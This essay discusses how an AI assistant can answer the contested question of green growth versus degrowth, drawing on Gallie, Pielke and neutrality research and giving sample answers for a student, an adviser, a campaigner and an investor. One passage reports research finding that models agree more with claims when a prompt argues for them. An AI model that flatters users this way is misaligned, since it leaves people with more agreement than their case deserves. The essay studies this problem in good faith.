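Even if the sample were perfect, expertise in climate policy wouldn't give anyone special authority over what an economy is for. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) imagined a sport with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction, and each has its own supporters. At any moment, everyone can see which team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters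 don't accept this as proof that it plays best.

Gallie thought that arguments about democracy, art and social justice work like this, and he called such concepts essentially contested. They express approval of an achievement. People can rank the parts of that achievement differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added that the sides must look back to a shared model, and that competition between them should plausibly help develop what they all value. He included these two conditions to distinguish essentially contested concepts from plain confusion.

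Statisticians can measure GDP by agreed rules, so it isn't an essentially contested concept. "Prosperity" is a much better candidate. It includes income, health, security, free time and a liveable environment, and supporters of green growth and degrowth rank these differently. It is less clear what their shared model would be, though Gallie admitted that his own examples didn't fit every condition exactly. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, makes a similar point about professionalism in medicine. Ranking the parts of prosperity is a moral judgement, so rival accounts can differ without either being mistaken. On that part of the growth question, a count of experts would show only how much support each account has, like a count of supporters in Gallie's sport.

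Evidence can still be useful. Gallie insisted that these disputes are genuine, and that an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert. If several rich countries cut emissions by 10% a year for a decade while growing, someone undecided between green growth and degrowth would have good reason to choose green growth. A committed degrowth supporter might not switch, but should find the result troubling.

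### Answering conditionally

> It depends on what you expect and what you value. If you expect clean technology to cut emissions several times faster than it has so far, rich countries can keep growing and should push that technology hard. If you doubt it will, and want everyone in the world to have an equal share of the remaining carbon budget, there is a strong case for planning lower production. If you think GDP is a poor guide to welfare, governments should set social and environmental goals directly and accept whatever growth results.

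This is close to what Roger Pielke, who writes about science and politics, calls an honest broker. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007), a review of Pielke's book on the subject, quotes him as saying that the broker tries to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", so that decision-makers can narrow it according to their own values. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares this to a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without telling them which to choose.

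He contrasts the broker with three other roles. A pure scientist stays out of policy, a science arbiter answers factual questions, and an issue advocate argues for a preferred option. He doesn't object to open advocacy, but warns against "stealth" advocates, who present their preferences as science. An assistant could become one without anybody intending it, for example by giving a forecast without stating the growth rate it assumes, or by giving the mainstream answer's "No".

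Conditional answers can easily become long and evasive. Three yes-or-no assumptions produce eight possible cases and six produce 64, so the assistant has to choose which assumptions to mention, and that choice can favour one side. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* contrasts Pielke's broker with the "thoughtful partisan", an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. The thoughtful partisan accepts that all analysis serves some interests and values but still tries to help people solve shared problems. Pielke says that brokering is very hard for one person and best done by a committee.

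These are good objections to a conditional answer that treats every "if" as equally likely. The assistant can avoid most of the problem by mentioning only the assumptions that would change the conclusion and saying how well the evidence supports each. In the sample answer, it should add that no country has sustained emission cuts at the speed the first "if" requires. Someone who wanted a recommendation would then know which part of the case for growth is weakest.

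### Answering within the user's own framework

Suppose the user has said that she is an ecological economist and sees the economy as part of a finite earth.

> Yes, on that view rich countries should first limit the energy and materials they use, and let GDP fall if necessary. A cap on resource extraction would limit that use directly. The hardest part is paying for pensions and public services while production shrinks, so a plan should start there.

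Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to answer from a chosen perspective steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of it. This policy suits people who have already chosen a framework and want to work within it. An ecological economist who asks how to fund pensions, for example, doesn't need to be told again why some people favour growth. Kuhn observed that schools that keep arguing with their rivals over fundamentals have less energy for their own research.

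She may also never hear what is wrong with her plan. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models agree more with a claim when the prompt includes arguments for it, and less when it includes arguments against it. A user who explains her framework at length supplies arguments for it, so she may get more agreement than her case deserves. Millions of users could each get competent advice from their own side and conclude that the other side has no good arguments.

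The assistant can reduce this risk by accepting the user's premises and adding the best objection from outside them. For the ecological economist, the objection might be that caps and carbon prices could reduce environmental damage without the need to plan for lower GDP. The assistant should also adopt a framework only when the user has stated one. A job title isn't enough, since some ecologists support green growth.

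### Why refusing to answer isn't neutral

An assistant could decline to answer and let the user decide. Fisher and colleagues argue that this isn't neutral either, because taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In the debate over growth, that side is current policy. They also argue that moderate views aren't neutral, because they are positions too. An assistant that recommended agrowth as a compromise would be taking van den Bergh's side.

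They conclude that full political neutrality is impossible, but that an assistant can be more or less neutral. They describe eight ways to get closer, each with a drawback. Refusal, for example, is clear but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is fair, but it can overwhelm the reader or make weak views look credible. Treating all users alike is consistent but ignores what they need. Reflecting each user's views gives users more control but can reinforce their biases.

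The impossibility claim depends partly on a demanding definition of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind may be possible for someone who accepts values such as tolerance. An argument is neutral in this narrower sense if it doesn't rely on one idea of the good life being superior. The conditional answer comes closest to this, because it leaves the ranking of goods to the user. It therefore seems the best default, provided that the assistant states settled facts without hedging and keeps it short:

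> Scholars disagree about this, partly over evidence and partly over goals. Dozens of countries have cut emissions while growing, but none has sustained cuts as fast as a 1.5°C limit would require. If you think clean technology can make cuts that fast possible and you value higher incomes, growth is worth pursuing. If you doubt that it can, there is a case for planned reductions in production, though no rich country has tried this. Some researchers would ignore GDP and set social and environmental targets instead. Most governments still pursue growth.

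### Four users, four answers

The best form for an answer depends on who is asking and why. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test of neutrality with separate standards for factual questions, "should" questions, loaded questions and requests to argue one side. The test so far covers only left-right politics, but the same categories are useful for questions about growth. In every case, the assistant should keep the facts the same, disclose any assumption that affects the conclusion, and present the strongest objection.

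A student writing an essay needs to understand the dispute more than to reach a conclusion. An assistant can start well with the default answer and then explain what would settle each part. The student might then ask what the assistant thinks. Tillson notes that "I believe this" is a weaker endorsement than "this is true", but it is still an endorsement. Warnick and Smith want teachers to have more flexibility than Hand's rule allows, because learning to be rational involves more than hearing a neutral account. An assistant could follow their advice by showing how it would weigh a piece of evidence. It should be more careful than a teacher about sharing a verdict on growth, because it may give the same verdict to very many students.

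A minister's adviser has to recommend something, and needs options with their risks.

| Option | When it makes most sense | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the growth target and tighten climate policy | Clean technology can spread much faster than it has so far | Emissions may stay too high if it doesn't |
| Drop the target and set welfare and environmental goals | GDP is a poor guide to what voters care about | Budgets and pensions may still depend on growth |
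| Plan lower production and consumption | Technology won't be fast enough, and voters will accept the change | No rich country has tried it, and jobs and public finances are at risk |

The assistant can also suggest steps that are useful under all three options, such as checking whether the state could still pay pensions if growth fell to 0.5% a year. If the adviser asks which option the assistant would choose, it should briefly say which assumptions the choice depends on and which of them the evidence supports best, because a long list of considerations wouldn't help someone with a meeting in an hour.

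A degrowth campaigner who wants a speech should get a persuasive one. Inserting the case for green growth into every paragraph would ruin it, and the audience knows that a campaigner is taking a side. The assistant might write:

> Governments keep promising us clean growth. Some countries have cut emissions while growing, but far too slowly to keep warming to 1.5°C. How much longer should we wait for them to speed up?

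An assistant writing a speech for a degrowth campaigner shouldn't claim that no country has ever cut emissions while growing, even if that would get more applause. Outside the speech, it should warn the campaigner that opponents will ask how a planned reduction would avoid the unemployment of a recession, and offer to draft a reply. A campaigner for green growth should get a speech of the same quality and a warning about the speed of emission cuts.

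An investor who wants one number for long-run growth in rich countries is asking for a forecast. The assistant can give one without deciding whether growth is good:

> About 1.5% a year after inflation is a reasonable assumption, with 1% to 2% as a plausible range. Over 25 years, an economy would grow by 28% at 1%, 45% at 1.5% and 64% at 2%.

This answer is shorter than the others but still includes the disclosures that matter to an investor. The strongest objection is that recent decades may be a poor guide, because an ageing population could slow growth and new technology could speed it up. If the investor instead asked for a score from 1 to 10 on whether rich countries should stop growing, the assistant should explain why it won't give one. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that forced-choice formats make balance impossible.

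### A procedure for paradigm disputes

1. Split the question into separate claims. For each one, ask what evidence would change the mind of an informed opponent. If both sides would accept the same evidence, it is a contested fact. If they reject each other's evidence, or would still disagree after accepting all of it, the dispute is at least partly between paradigms.
2. State settled facts directly, and give a best estimate with a range for facts that are still uncertain.
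3. Look for assumptions in the question and in the draft answer, such as a growth rate, a time period, or the idea that slow growth is a problem. Disclose any that would change the conclusion.
4. List the positions that have serious support and say who holds them. Check for any that don't fit on a line between two sides.
5. Give a conditional answer with two or three assumptions that separate the positions, and say how well the evidence supports each assumption.
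6. Adjust the length and format to what the user needs to do. If they have asked for one side or stated a framework, work within it and add the strongest objection.
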